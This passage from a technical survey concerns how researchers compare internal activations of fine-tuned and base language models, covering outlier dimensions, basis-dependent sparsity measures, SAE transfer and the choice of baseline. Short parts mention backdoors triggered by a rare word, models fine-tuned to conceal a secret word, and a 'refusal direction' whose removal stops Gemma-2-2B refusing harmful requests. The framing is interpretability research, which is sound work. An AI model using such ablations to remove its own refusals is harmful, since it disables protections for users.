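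Squaring gives extreme tokens even more weight. If the 99 ordinary tokens become 20% longer, the root mean square of the norms rises by only 0.02%. Chen and colleagues ranked their safety neurons using a root mean square over tokens, so a few tokens could in principle put a neuron at the top of the ranking. An and colleagues found extreme values among neuron activations inside MLP blocks, though only in a few early and late layers. The risk was smaller for Chen and colleagues because they scored only generated tokens, which excludes the first token of the prompt.

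### What the dominant coordinates do for the model

Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much individual coordinates contribute to cosine similarity in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum in which each coordinate i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖). They averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In GPT-2's last layer, one coordinate contributed 76% of the average similarity and three contributed 97%. In XLNet's tenth layer, a single coordinate contributed 99%.

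In the eleventh layer of BERT, the top coordinate out of 768 largely determined which tokens seemed similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed it, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. If that coordinate had been large but constant, it would have raised all similarities together, and the other coordinates would still have determined which pairs were most alike.

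They then set coordinates to zero one at a time in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated similarity had almost no effect. The mismatch between influence on similarity and influence on predictions was milder in BERT. Across the models, these coordinates often affected predictions more than an average coordinate did, but far less than they affected the similarity scores. Their values mostly tracked whether a token came first or was a full stop.

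Sun, Chen and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. When they set four massive activations in Llama-2-7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, became infinite. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. The depth of the intervention probably explains much of the difference. Sun, Chen and colleagues intervened at layer 2, before the attention heads that rely on these values, while Timkey and van Schijndel intervened near the output, after most of those heads had run. A large coordinate can therefore be vital in one layer and nearly irrelevant in another, so its importance can't be judged from its size alone.

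### Size measures that move in opposite directions

Changing the statistic alone does not solve the problem. McClendon and colleagues followed three measures of the sink token's vector during pretraining: its largest absolute value, the ratio of that value to the median, and the root mean square of all its entries. In a model with 51 million parameters, the ratio at layer 5 rose throughout training to about 400. The largest value peaked around step 20,000 of 40,000 and then fell, but the median fell faster, so the ratio kept rising. For instance, if the largest value drops from 200 to 160 while the median drops from 1 to 0.4, the ratio doubles from 200 to 400. Two researchers using the same checkpoints could therefore disagree about whether extreme activations grew or shrank, depending on which measure they chose.

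The root mean square can also fall while a vector becomes more concentrated in a few coordinates. In Pythia-410m, a public model with many saved checkpoints, the three largest coordinates held 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at step 143,000. The token's root mean square rose to a peak during training, then declined as the vector became sparser.

To find out what drives the overall scale, McClendon and colleagues continued training the small model from a checkpoint near the peak. Without weight decay, the median activation kept rising. With weight decay, it fell over the period they compared, by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% at a falling one. The largest activation, however, levelled off at a constant learning rate. In separate runs with different amounts of weight decay, the peak of the largest activation was roughly proportional to one over the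 square root of the weight decay, so four times the decay would roughly halve the peak.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw a similar effect at a more realistic size. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed one setting at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are, and lower perplexity is better.

| Run | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
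|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 100 billion tokens | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| 200 billion tokens | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |
| Extra normalisation of block outputs | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |

Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation and made the model slightly worse. Training for twice as long halved the largest activation, while sinks became more common and predictions improved. The size of a model's largest activation therefore doesn't indicate the model's quality or the strength of its sinks.

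All of these runs are pretraining runs, so applying their results to fine-tuning is an inference. Fine-tuning the same model on the same data with and without weight decay could produce activations of different typical sizes, and a different learning-rate schedule could widen the gap. McClendon and colleagues used a peak learning rate 60 times the one in the earlier fine-tuning estimate, so the effect is probably much smaller in a short fine-tuning run. A control fine-tune should still use the same weight decay, learning-rate schedule and number of steps.

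The random seed also affects which coordinates are largest, but this matters mainly for models that were pretrained separately. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differ only in their seed share none of their three largest sink coordinates, which were 357, 130 and 966 in one, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the default version, the final three held the top ranks from about step 4,000 until the end of training. A fine-tuned model starts from weights in which these coordinates are already established, so it should normally inherit them. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the positions and values of massive activations stayed largely the same after instruction tuning in Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. In Mixtral, however, massive activations disappeared from the newline token.

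### Under 1% of tokens can break a comparison

Experiments in 2024 that moved SAEs between base and chat models showed that a few tokens can distort a comparison. The norm cutoffs mentioned earlier for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral come from the same experiments. The experimenters trained one SAE on a middle layer of each base model and another on the same layer of its chat version, then tested each SAE on the other model's activations. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the SAEs transferred well on ordinary tokens. When the experimenters put the base SAE's reconstructions into the chat version of Mistral, the model predicted text almost as well as it did with the chat SAE's.

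The SAEs failed on tokens with abnormally long vectors. These made up between 0.05% and 0.22% of tokens, but including them caused errors that spread through later layers and inflated the average reconstruction error. In the base version of Mistral, 63% of these tokens were start markers and most of the rest were first newlines. Training the base SAE further on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations largely fixed the problem, compared with the 800 million tokens used to train the original.

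Fine-tuning also changed which tokens were extreme. In base Qwen, all the extreme tokens were start markers. In the chat version, the share of tokens that were extreme more than tripled, and 71% of them were other tokens within the first ten positions. A rule that drops only the first token would have missed these. On Gemma 2B, the SAEs failed to transfer even with the extreme tokens excluded, and the chat version's weights turned out to be unusually far from the base model's.

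### Corrections and what they leave out

The simplest correction is to leave out the first token, along with delimiters in models such as Mistral-7B that have massive activations on them. A norm cutoff is a safer way to find these tokens because of cases like Qwen. If a token is extreme in either model, it should be removed from both so that the two averages cover the same text. Medians over tokens need no cutoff, but they hide real changes that affect only a few tokens, such as a backdoor that responds to one rare word.

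Standardising corrects for outlier dimensions by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary on the same scale. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this against human ratings of word similarity. Standardised vectors matched the ratings better than raw ones in every model and layer except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also had very high variance. Comparing vectors by the ranks of their entries instead of the values also helped, though often by less.

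The order of these steps matters. Suppose a coordinate is near 0 on 99 tokens and 1,000 on the last. Its standard deviation is about 99.5, so standardising shrinks any ordinary variation in that coordinate about a hundredfold. Removing the extreme token first avoids this. When comparing two models, researchers should standardise both with the base model's means and standard deviations. Using each model's own mean subtracts any constant shift that fine-tuning added, which may be what the researcher wants to find. Standardising also enlarges coordinates that barely vary, and these may contain little but noise.

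A more basic objection is that the model uses its extreme activations, so a comparison that removes them leaves out part of how it works. Llama-2-7B collapses without its four massive activations, which is strong evidence that they matter. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tests whether a different design makes them unnecessary. Vemula split the residual stream into a scratchpad that blocks can overwrite and a protected channel that alone determines the output. The extreme coordinate reappeared in the protected channel, concentrated on the first token, and a stronger penalty on writing to the channel made it more concentrated. The channel should have stayed free of massive activations if they were a side effect of using one stream for both purposes.

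The function does not depend on a particular size, though. The rebuilt outlier was 7 times the median coordinate, compared with 28 times in an ordinary model of the same size, and the two models predicted text about equally well. In the runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, an extra normalisation step cut the largest activation by 86% with almost no loss of attention sinks. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations in Llama-2-7B with their averages over many texts, accuracy stayed at 69%, so performance depended on these values being present but little on how they varied. A fine-tuned model whose massive activations are 20% smaller may therefore work exactly as before.

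Dropping the first token from the averages would not remove the effect of a change in how strongly a head attends to its sink. An and colleagues found that sink tokens have unusually small value vectors, the vectors that attention copies to other tokens, so a head writes less when it attends more to its sink. If fine-tuning lowers the sink's share of attention from 90% to 80%, the share left for all other tokens doubles, and the head's contribution to the residual stream roughly doubles too. This would change the activations of later tokens. The attention share can't be read from those activations, so it is worth recording separately for each head.

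## Sparsity and per-coordinate changes depend on the basis

Leaving out extreme tokens and standardising coordinates both use the model's own coordinates. So do sparsity scores and rankings of the coordinates that changed most. They rely on premise 3, that each coordinate has a meaning and keeps it across both models. But the residual stream's coordinates are one choice of basis among infinitely many. Expressing the same vector in another basis can make a sparse activation dense, or a dense one sparse, without changing the model's output.

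### Rotating a vector

An orthogonal matrix Q, meaning one for which QᵀQ = I, turns or mirrors all vectors together. Papers on language models usually call this a rotation. It preserves length, because

‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = xᵀx = ‖x‖²

One example in four dimensions is the Hadamard matrix with rows ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1). It turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The vector's length stays at 1, but the number of non-zero entries rises from one to four.

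Three common measures put a number on this difference. For a vector x with d entries:

Thresholded L0 = share of entries with |xᵢ| ≤ ε

Hoyer score = (√d − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√d − 1)

Top-k energy = squares of the largest k% of entries, summed / squares of all entries, summed

‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the ordinary norm. The Hoyer score, from *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, equals 1 only if a single entry is non-zero, and 0 only if all entries have the same size. For (1, 0, 0, 0), the score is (2 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 1. After the rotation, ‖x‖₁ is 2, so the score is (2 − 2) / (2 − 1) = 0.

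Rescaling a vector doesn't change its Hoyer score or top-k energy, but it can change its thresholded L0. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) lists scale invariance among six properties that a good measure should have, none of which concerns rotation. Of the 15 measures it compares, only the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, has all six.

No useful sparsity measure can stay the same under every rotation. A rotation can turn any vector into any other vector of the same length, so a measure that rotations don't change can depend only on the vector's length. If it also ignores length, it gives every nonzero vector the same value.

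The choice of basis can reverse the apparent effect of fine-tuning. Suppose training changes an activation from (2, 0, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 1, 1), and a second researcher applies the Hadamard matrix to both vectors before reading them.

| Coordinates | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Hoyer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 1, 1) | falls from 1 to 0.11 |
| Rotated | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | rises from 0 to 0.49 |

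One researcher would report that fine-tuning made the activation denser, and the other that it made the activation sparser. They would agree on the norm of the activation difference (1.73) and on the cosine similarity (0.76), because rotation does not change either value.

Sparsity measures can also disagree within one basis. For example, suppose one vector has one entry of 10 and 99 entries of 1, and another has 20 entries of 1 and 80 zeros. The first is sparser by top-5% energy (0.52 against 0.25), but the second is sparser by the Hoyer score (0.61 against 0.25).

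### Rotating a whole model

Rotating vectors on paper would matter little if the model depended on its own coordinates. For the residual stream it mostly doesn't. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short derivation. Write a block as F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where W_in reads from the stream, σ is the non-linear step and W_out writes back to the stream. Replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out. If the stream now holds Qx, the block outputs

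Q W_out σ(W_in Qᵀ Q x) = Q W_out σ(W_in x) = Q F(x)

The rotation cancels before the non-linear step, and the output matrix restores it. The new stream is Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)), so the same rotation carries through every layer. If we also multiply the embeddings by Q and undo the rotation before the logits, the model makes exactly the same predictions as before.

RMSNorm is compatible with this rotation because Qx has the same length as x, but its gains act on single coordinates, so they have to be moved into the next weight matrix first. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1), and an arbitrary rotation would not preserve that direction. Engineers can solve this by building the subtraction into neighbouring weights before they rotate.

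In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) used such a rotation to store Llama-2 models in 4-bit numbers, which extreme values normally make difficult. They multiplied the weights by a large Hadamard matrix with random signs. This removed the outliers from the stream and, apart from rounding, left the output unchanged. By the same arithmetic as in four dimensions, a massive activation of 2,622 in a stream of 4,096 coordinates becomes 2,622 / 64, or about 41, in every coordinate. Before the rotation, one coordinate holds nearly all of the squared length, and afterward each holds about 0.02%.

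Other rotations concentrate a vector in fewer entries. *La RoSA* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses such rotations to skip computation by setting small entries to zero. It chooses each layer's rotation by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, and keeps only the largest entries in the new coordinates. With 40% of the entries at zero, the perplexity of Llama-2-7B rose by only 0.17, and accuracy was 1.77% higher than with a method that drops small entries in the original coordinates. So how sparse Llama-2-7B's activations look, and how easily they can be made sparser, depends on the basis, although the full model computes the same thing in every basis.

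Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base coordinate by coordinate is still meaningful. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, and nothing in fine-tuning favors rotating the whole residual stream, so the two models normally share a basis and the comparison is well defined. But it measures how the change lines up with a particular set of axes, which matters only if those axes are themselves meaningful.

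### Where the axes do matter

In an MLP block, the choice of basis matters because the non-linear step treats each neuron separately. ReLU, the simplest such step, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we instead rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1). Because the results differ, no change to the other weight matrices can compensate for a rotation of the neurons. We can still reorder the neurons and, as the gated MLPs showed, rescale them to some extent without changing the block's output, if we adjust the other weights to match.

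Ashkboos and colleagues could rotate the value vectors inside each attention head and undo the rotation in the head's output matrix, so the coordinates of those vectors are as arbitrary as the residual stream's. They could not do the same for queries and keys, because most current models apply a position-dependent operation to these after computing them.

Even for MLP neurons, what counts as sparse depends on the activation function. ReLU outputs exact zeros for negative inputs, whereas GELU and SiLU usually output small values that, as *ReLU² Wins* (2024) stresses, are not exactly zero. The same is true of SwiGLU, the gated form used in Llama and many other models, because it contains SiLU. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters had 94.8% exact zeros with ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU. A version trained with SiLU and switched to ReLU for fine-tuning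 reached 79.9% but performed worse than the models it was compared with.

This difference is weak evidence of a difference in ability. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch with each of the three functions, and the models performed similarly despite large differences in sparsity.

With SiLU, a researcher has to choose how close to zero an output must be for the neuron to count as inactive. An input of −6 gives an output of about −0.015 and an input of −7 gives about −0.006, so with a cutoff of 0.01, only the neuron with input −7 counts as inactive. If fine-tuning moved many inputs from −6 to −7, the model would look much sparser even though each of those outputs had changed by less than 0.01. The zero point is also partly a convention. *RoShift* (2026) describes methods that shift neuron outputs so that more of them fall near zero, which creates sparsity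 absent from the original outputs.

Liu and colleagues also found that in Llama-3-8B, a fixed cutoff calibrated on sample text missed its target share of zeros on other text, by an amount that varied between datasets. Tokens at the start of a text needed far lower cutoffs than later ones. They point out that a small activation can still have a large effect if the weights that multiply it are large. Zhao and colleagues applied the same cutoff, 0.01, to the residual stream at every layer. Both that number and the choice of axes are open to question.

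### Why the residual stream has preferred axes at all

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah at Anthropic investigated why the stream has outlier dimensions. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 at least once in their test batch. If the coordinates were arbitrary, these outliers should not exist, because a large feature would point in a random direction and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each coordinate, as the massive activation does after rotation.

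The researchers used kurtosis to avoid depending on a cutoff. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the average fourth power of the entries divided by the square of their average second power. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and the entries of a vector pointing in a random direction look Gaussian. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation to them.

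They then tested possible causes:

- LayerNorm depends slightly on the basis, so they replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that does not. The heavy tails stayed and, if anything, grew.
- Limited numerical precision might favour keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. They rotated all of the trained model's weights at random, and the loss moved by tiny amounts, less than it varies between random seeds.
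- They trained a model that applied a fixed random rotation whenever a block wrote to the stream and undid it whenever a block read from it. It learned as well as the original. The stream now had a kurtosis of 3, while the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the blocks computed in.

The models therefore don't need preferred axes, but something in training creates them anyway. The remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard optimiser, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. This makes Adam's path depend on the axes in which the computer stores the weights. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4). Plain gradient descent steps in that direction whatever the coordinates. Adam's early steps are close to (1, 1), because it divides each entry by its own size. In a basis where the same gradient is (5, 0), Adam would step along (1, 0), which is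 the direction (3, 4) in the original coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues had not trained a model without Adam and called their conclusion provisional. Caples and Neuhaus ran that experiment in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, using a 12-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With stochastic gradient descent it stayed near 0, though the model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The result is clear, but the model is very small. McClendon and colleagues mention that other researchers replaced Adam and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers.

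The axes of the residual stream have some significance because of the optimiser's arithmetic, but that gives no reason to expect a coordinate to stand for a concept. Fine-tuning keeps these axes and usually continues with Adam, so coordinate 1415 plausibly plays a similar role in both models, though a person may not be able to name that role.

Ranking coordinates by how much they change can miss a learned component that affects the output. In the earlier example, a component of length 3 in a vector of length 100 was enough to flip an answer. If its direction is random, the component changes each of the 4,096 coordinates by about 3 / 64, or 0.047. A typical coordinate has size 100 / 64, or 1.56, so each changes by about 3% and none stands out. An outlier dimension with a value of 100 that drifts by 1% changes by 1, about twenty times as much as the learned component changes any coordinate.

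### Harder questions and sparser states

The most extensive recent case for reading meaning into sparsity concerns the inputs of a model instead of its training. Jin and colleagues measured the last hidden state, the final-layer vector at the last token of the prompt, mainly in Qwen2.5 and Llama models. They made questions harder in four ways and found sparser states each time:

- On competition mathematics, sparsity rose with the difficulty level.
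- Multiple-choice questions with 15 or 20 options gave sparser states than the same questions with 10.
- When the prompt contradicted what the model had learned, top-5% energy rose by about 0.06 in Qwen2.5-3B.
- Longer background texts, from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, gave sparser states in the last layers.

The pattern is clearer in averages than for single questions. Across the five difficulty levels of one benchmark, the correlation exceeded 0.89, a figure probably based on averages over the problems at each level. For individual problems in a larger collection, the correlation between difficulty and top-5% energy was 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty accounts for about 2% and 7% of the variation. At layer 8 of the smaller model the sign reversed, to −0.07. Jin and colleagues take this as a reason to measure at the last layer, where the trend is most stable.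 When layers are compared before and after fine-tuning, the same change in sparsity may therefore indicate harder input in one layer and easier input in another.

Their explanation is that familiar inputs get dense representations and unfamiliar ones stay sparse. To watch this develop, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch on artificial facts linked by logical rules.

| Stage of training | Top-5% energy | Accuracy |
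|---|---|---|
| Start | about 0.275 | near 10% |
| About step 1,300 | about 0.318 | above 60% |
| Step 5,000 | about 0.278 | about 75% |

They describe the rise as selecting features and the fall as consolidating them. A reading of about 0.28 fits both an untrained network and one that has learned most of its task, so a researcher who saw only the first and last checkpoints would conclude that training had barely changed the representation. During fine-tuning, a rise in sparsity is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the model is in the early phase of learning something new or that the text has become less familiar to it.

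Those two similar readings are close to what Gaussian entries would give. If the entries of a long vector are Gaussian, the largest 5% hold 27.9% of its squared length and the largest 10% hold 43.9%. The trained toy model ended at about 27.8% and 44.2%. Any long vector would show about the same values after a random rotation, however much it encodes. The final state may therefore hold plenty of structure along directions that are not aligned with the axes, which top-k energy cannot detect. On this view, the peak in the middle of training is a temporary alignment with the axes, which could have come from Adam or from the feature selection that Jin and colleagues propose.

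Their mathematical account of the curve does not settle the question, because it derives the early concentration from weight decay and they trained the toy models without any. The gap between easy and hard inputs was also small in these models. At step 2,500, top-5% energy was 29.6% for memorised facts and 30.1% for the hardest ones, and the smaller toy models showed no clear trend.

The best argument for the finding is that it holds across several measures. Jin and colleagues report top-5% and top-10% energy, the Hoyer score and an "effective rank", and these move together across subjects, model sizes and kinds of difficulty. When they chose worked examples whose sparsity matched that of the question, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.2% for an existing selection method. That difference of seven problems is weak support.

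Agreement between the measures rules out a quirk of one formula. It does not make the result independent of the basis, because every one of them starts from the same list of coordinates. The name "effective rank" suggests an exception, since rank is a property that rotation preserves. Here, though, it is calculated from how evenly the squared entries of one vector are spread over its coordinates:

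effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / d, where pᵢ = xᵢ² / ‖x‖²

A random rotation would bring it to about 0.48 for any long vector, the Hoyer score to about 0.2, and top-5% energy to about 0.28. The trend with difficulty would nearly disappear from all of these measures.

The trend is real in the model's own coordinates. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, top-5% energy was between 0.57 and 0.76 in one set of prompts, far above the 0.28 expected for a randomly oriented vector, so its final-layer states line up strongly with some axes. The trend might arise because a few outlier dimensions stay large on hard questions while the rest shrink, which could be tested by removing those dimensions before measuring. Measuring concentration independently of the basis requires many vectors. The singular values of a matrix of activations, which describe how widely the vectors spread in different directions, do not change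 under rotation.

### One fine-tune, two verdicts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides another kind of basis, and researchers have some reason to think that each entry in it represents something. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Ruhaan Chopra compared the two bases on the same activations. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The first three used 2,000 examples each and the last used 50. Chopra then used SAEs trained on the original model to convert the activations from before and after fine-tuning into latents. The table gives the cosine similarity between before and after at the end of training.

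| Task | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 13 | Raw, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 13 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that extensive rewriting is not visible in the raw figures. Layer 22 changed most in both bases, but the order of some other effects depends on the basis. In the raw activations of layer 22, training on tool calls had a slightly larger effect than training on refusals. In the latents, it had less than half the effect of training on refusals, measured by the distance from 1. For mathematics, layer 13 changed more than layer 7 in one basis and less in the other.

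A large coordinate shared by both models may be inflating the raw figures. The SAE subtracts a fixed vector before encoding an activation, which removes part of what the two models have in common. Some of the gap between 0.960 and 0.557 may therefore come from removing that inflation.

A small change in the inputs to SAE latents can cause a large change in the latents. These SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a learned threshold, and otherwise leaves the input unchanged. Suppose three latents have a threshold of 2, and fine-tuning changes their inputs from (3, 2.1, 1.9) to (3, 1.9, 2.1). The inputs before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.998, but the latents change from (3, 2.1, 0) to (3, 0, 2.1), with a similarity of 0.67. A dictionary of 262,144 latents has many near their thresholds at any moment, and quite a few may point in similar directions,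 so that one can replace another with little effect on the reconstructed activation. However, Chopra found the same divergence with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents, which suggests that very fine-grained dictionaries are not the whole explanation.

As Chopra argues, any change in the latents must come from the model because the SAE stays frozen, but this doesn't establish how large the model's change was. The dictionary represents the fine-tuned model in terms of the original model's directions, so a new direction would appear as small changes scattered across old latents, or partly disappear into the reconstruction error. Training the dictionary on both models at once avoids this particular bias.

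We can't tell whether 0.557 is large or small without knowing how far the latents move under a meaningless change. Adding random noise of the same length as the activation difference would give one reference value, and a control fine-tune would give a better one. The four tasks can serve as weak controls. Latents with no apparent link to the training task, such as ones for obscure trivia, changed in all four cases, which suggests that part of the change is generic. Chopra reads this as a sign that fine-tuning is less precise than people assume, but threshold effects or general drift would produce the same pattern.

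The safest reading of the table is that activations changed most in the late layer, where many latents crossed their thresholds. Neither 0.960 nor 0.557 measures how much the model learned.

### Old features in new contexts

Even if a latent has a clear meaning in the base model, fine-tuning can change when it is active. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, propose that instruction tuning mostly works by making existing features activate in new contexts or at new strengths, and that it adds few new ones. They trained SAEs on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and applied them to the chat versions.

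The SAEs still reconstructed the activations well. The share of variance they left unexplained rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2–3% when the model changed as well. Earlier work had attributed such transfer to the similarity of the two models' activations. Galichin and colleagues tested this on only the tokens whose base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13–17% of tokens depending on the layer. On these tokens, the SAEs' squared reconstruction error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so the SAEs captured much of what was specific to the chat model.

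Different latents were active, though. The number active in both models, divided by the number active in at least one, was between 0.1 and 0.5. These SAEs keep exactly the 100 strongest latents, so the models shared between about 18 and 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues interpret the low overlap as a reallocation of features. Some of the turnover may come from the strict cut at rank 100, which has the same drawback as a threshold, because a tiny change can swap the latents ranked 100 and 101.

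Their study of refusals in Gemma-2-2B tests effects on behaviour as well as counting latents. They listed the latents that were more active on harmful than on harmless instructions, once for the chat model and once for the base model. Only 5 of the top 64 appeared in both lists. From each list they built an approximation of the chat model's "refusal direction", a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing. Removing the version built from the chat model's list lowered the share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base version lowered it only to about 70%. Adding the chat version to harmless prompts made the model refuse about half the time, compared with under 5% for the base version.

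This is much better evidence than a change in similarity, and it complicates premise 3. The latents keep their directions because both models use the same dictionary, but what they respond to has changed, so labels written for the base model may no longer fit. For example, a latent that used to respond to descriptions of crime could come to trigger refusals, and a table of feature changes would still list it under its old label.

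Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activations at the last token of its chat template and the base model's at a line break, since the base model has no template. Some of the 59 latents that appear in only one of the two lists could therefore reflect that difference in the prompt rather than fine-tuning.

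## The result depends on the baseline

Premise 4 is that a difference between two models comes from what the training taught. Unmatched prompts, like those in the refusal study, are only one way this premise can fail. Whether it holds depends on the checkpoint used for comparison, the text given to the models, the denominator used to calculate the percentage change, and how much the models would have differed regardless of what the training taught.

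### The reference checkpoint

After pretraining, a chat model usually goes through SFT, often DPO, and then online reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes its own answers, and a training algorithm, commonly PPO or GRPO, makes the highly rated ones more likely. Comparing the final model with the pretrained one measures the combined effect of all the stages after pretraining.

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) separated the training stages of Tulu 3, a public series of models that starts from Llama-3.1-8B. For each checkpoint, they listed the pairs of SAE latents, one from each of two layers, that were most strongly active together on ordinary text. They defined the distance between two checkpoints as the share of all listed pairs that appear on only one checkpoint's list.

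| Stage | Distance from the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Pretrained to SFT | 0.33 |
| SFT to DPO | 0.20 |
| DPO to reinforcement learning with PPO | 0.04 |
| DPO to reinforcement learning with GRPO | 0.09 |

Most of the difference between the last model and the pretrained one comes from SFT and DPO, so calling it the effect of reinforcement learning would be misleading. The PPO and GRPO models both started from the DPO model, but they differ from each other by 0.10, slightly more than either differs from the DPO model.

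Even a statistic that describes a single model needs a baseline. Chen, Le and colleagues found that the connections between latents were highly concentrated in a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained with GRPO, but they were just as concentrated before the training, when the top 1% of active latents in the later layer received 42.7% of the total connection weight. Without that comparison, the concentration might be mistaken for an effect of reinforcement learning.

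The choice of baseline checkpoint matters less when fine-tuning leaves a very strong trace. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent tried to identify the subject of a fine-tune from activation differences. The agent did about equally well whether the baseline was the chat model that was fine-tuned or the earlier pretrained model, although the trace was fainter with the pretrained model.

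### The text

Running both models on the same text isolates differences in how they compute. Running each on its own output is closer to how people use them, but differences in what they write then also affect the comparison. The texts then have to match in difficulty and length, since both can change sparsity within a single model.

Even when both models read the same text, its format can be more familiar to one of them. A chat template contains markers that the pretrained model may rarely have seen, and the chat model is less used to text without a template. Chen, Le and colleagues give the template as a possible reason why the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B moved further from its base than any of their Qwen models did. Template tokens also affect crosscoder results. Measuring with and without the template would show how much of a difference depends on it.

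The same fine-tune can change activations several times as much on text about one subject as on text about another, so no single number describes how much it changed the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) studied 20 fine-tuned versions of each of four models, each version trained to conceal a secret word, as in the game Taboo. The activations differed from the original model's by roughly three to five times as much on prompts from the game as on neutral prompts.

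This makes it risky to compare a change in behaviour on one kind of text with an internal change on another. In experiments by Chen, Le and colleagues, GRPO raised accuracy on function calling (calling software tools correctly) by 36 percentage points. On general web text, the internal change in the same models was no larger than the difference between repeated runs. Chen, Le and colleagues don't conclude that reinforcement learning improves behaviour with hardly any internal change, because the same measurement on function-calling text was too noisy to detect even the larger change from SFT.

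### The denominator

Correct percentages can give very different impressions of the same change, depending on the baseline. Suppose fine-tuning moves an activation of length 100 by 3 units, which is 3% of its length. If activations for different prompts typically lie 30 units apart, the same change is 10% of that distance. If a control fine-tune moves the activation by 2.5 units, the change is 120% of the control's.

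Blasi Núñez and colleagues divide by the variation between prompts. They scale all vectors to the same length and compute

activation shift = mean squared difference between the two models / variance between neutral prompts in the original model

A shift of 1 means that fine-tuning changed the activation about as much as it typically varies between neutral prompts. Because the vectors have equal lengths, the numerator is 2(1 − cosine similarity), so a similarity of 0.98 gives a numerator of 0.04. The shift is then 0.1 if the variance between prompts is 0.4, but 0.8 if the variance is 0.05.

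This choice handles a large coordinate that hardly varies better than cosine similarity alone. Such a coordinate makes the two models look alike, but it also makes different prompts look alike, so it shrinks both the numerator and the denominator. The drawback is that each model family has its own denominator. The median shift on Taboo prompts was 0.72 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.30 for Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning may have moved the Llama activations further, or neutral prompts may lie closer together in that model.

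### How much difference to expect anyway

Any training changes the weights, so a fine-tuned model's activations will differ from the original's even if the model learned nothing of interest. Researchers can use control fine-tunes to measure how large this difference tends to be. The results form a null distribution, the range of values to expect when the effect under study is absent.

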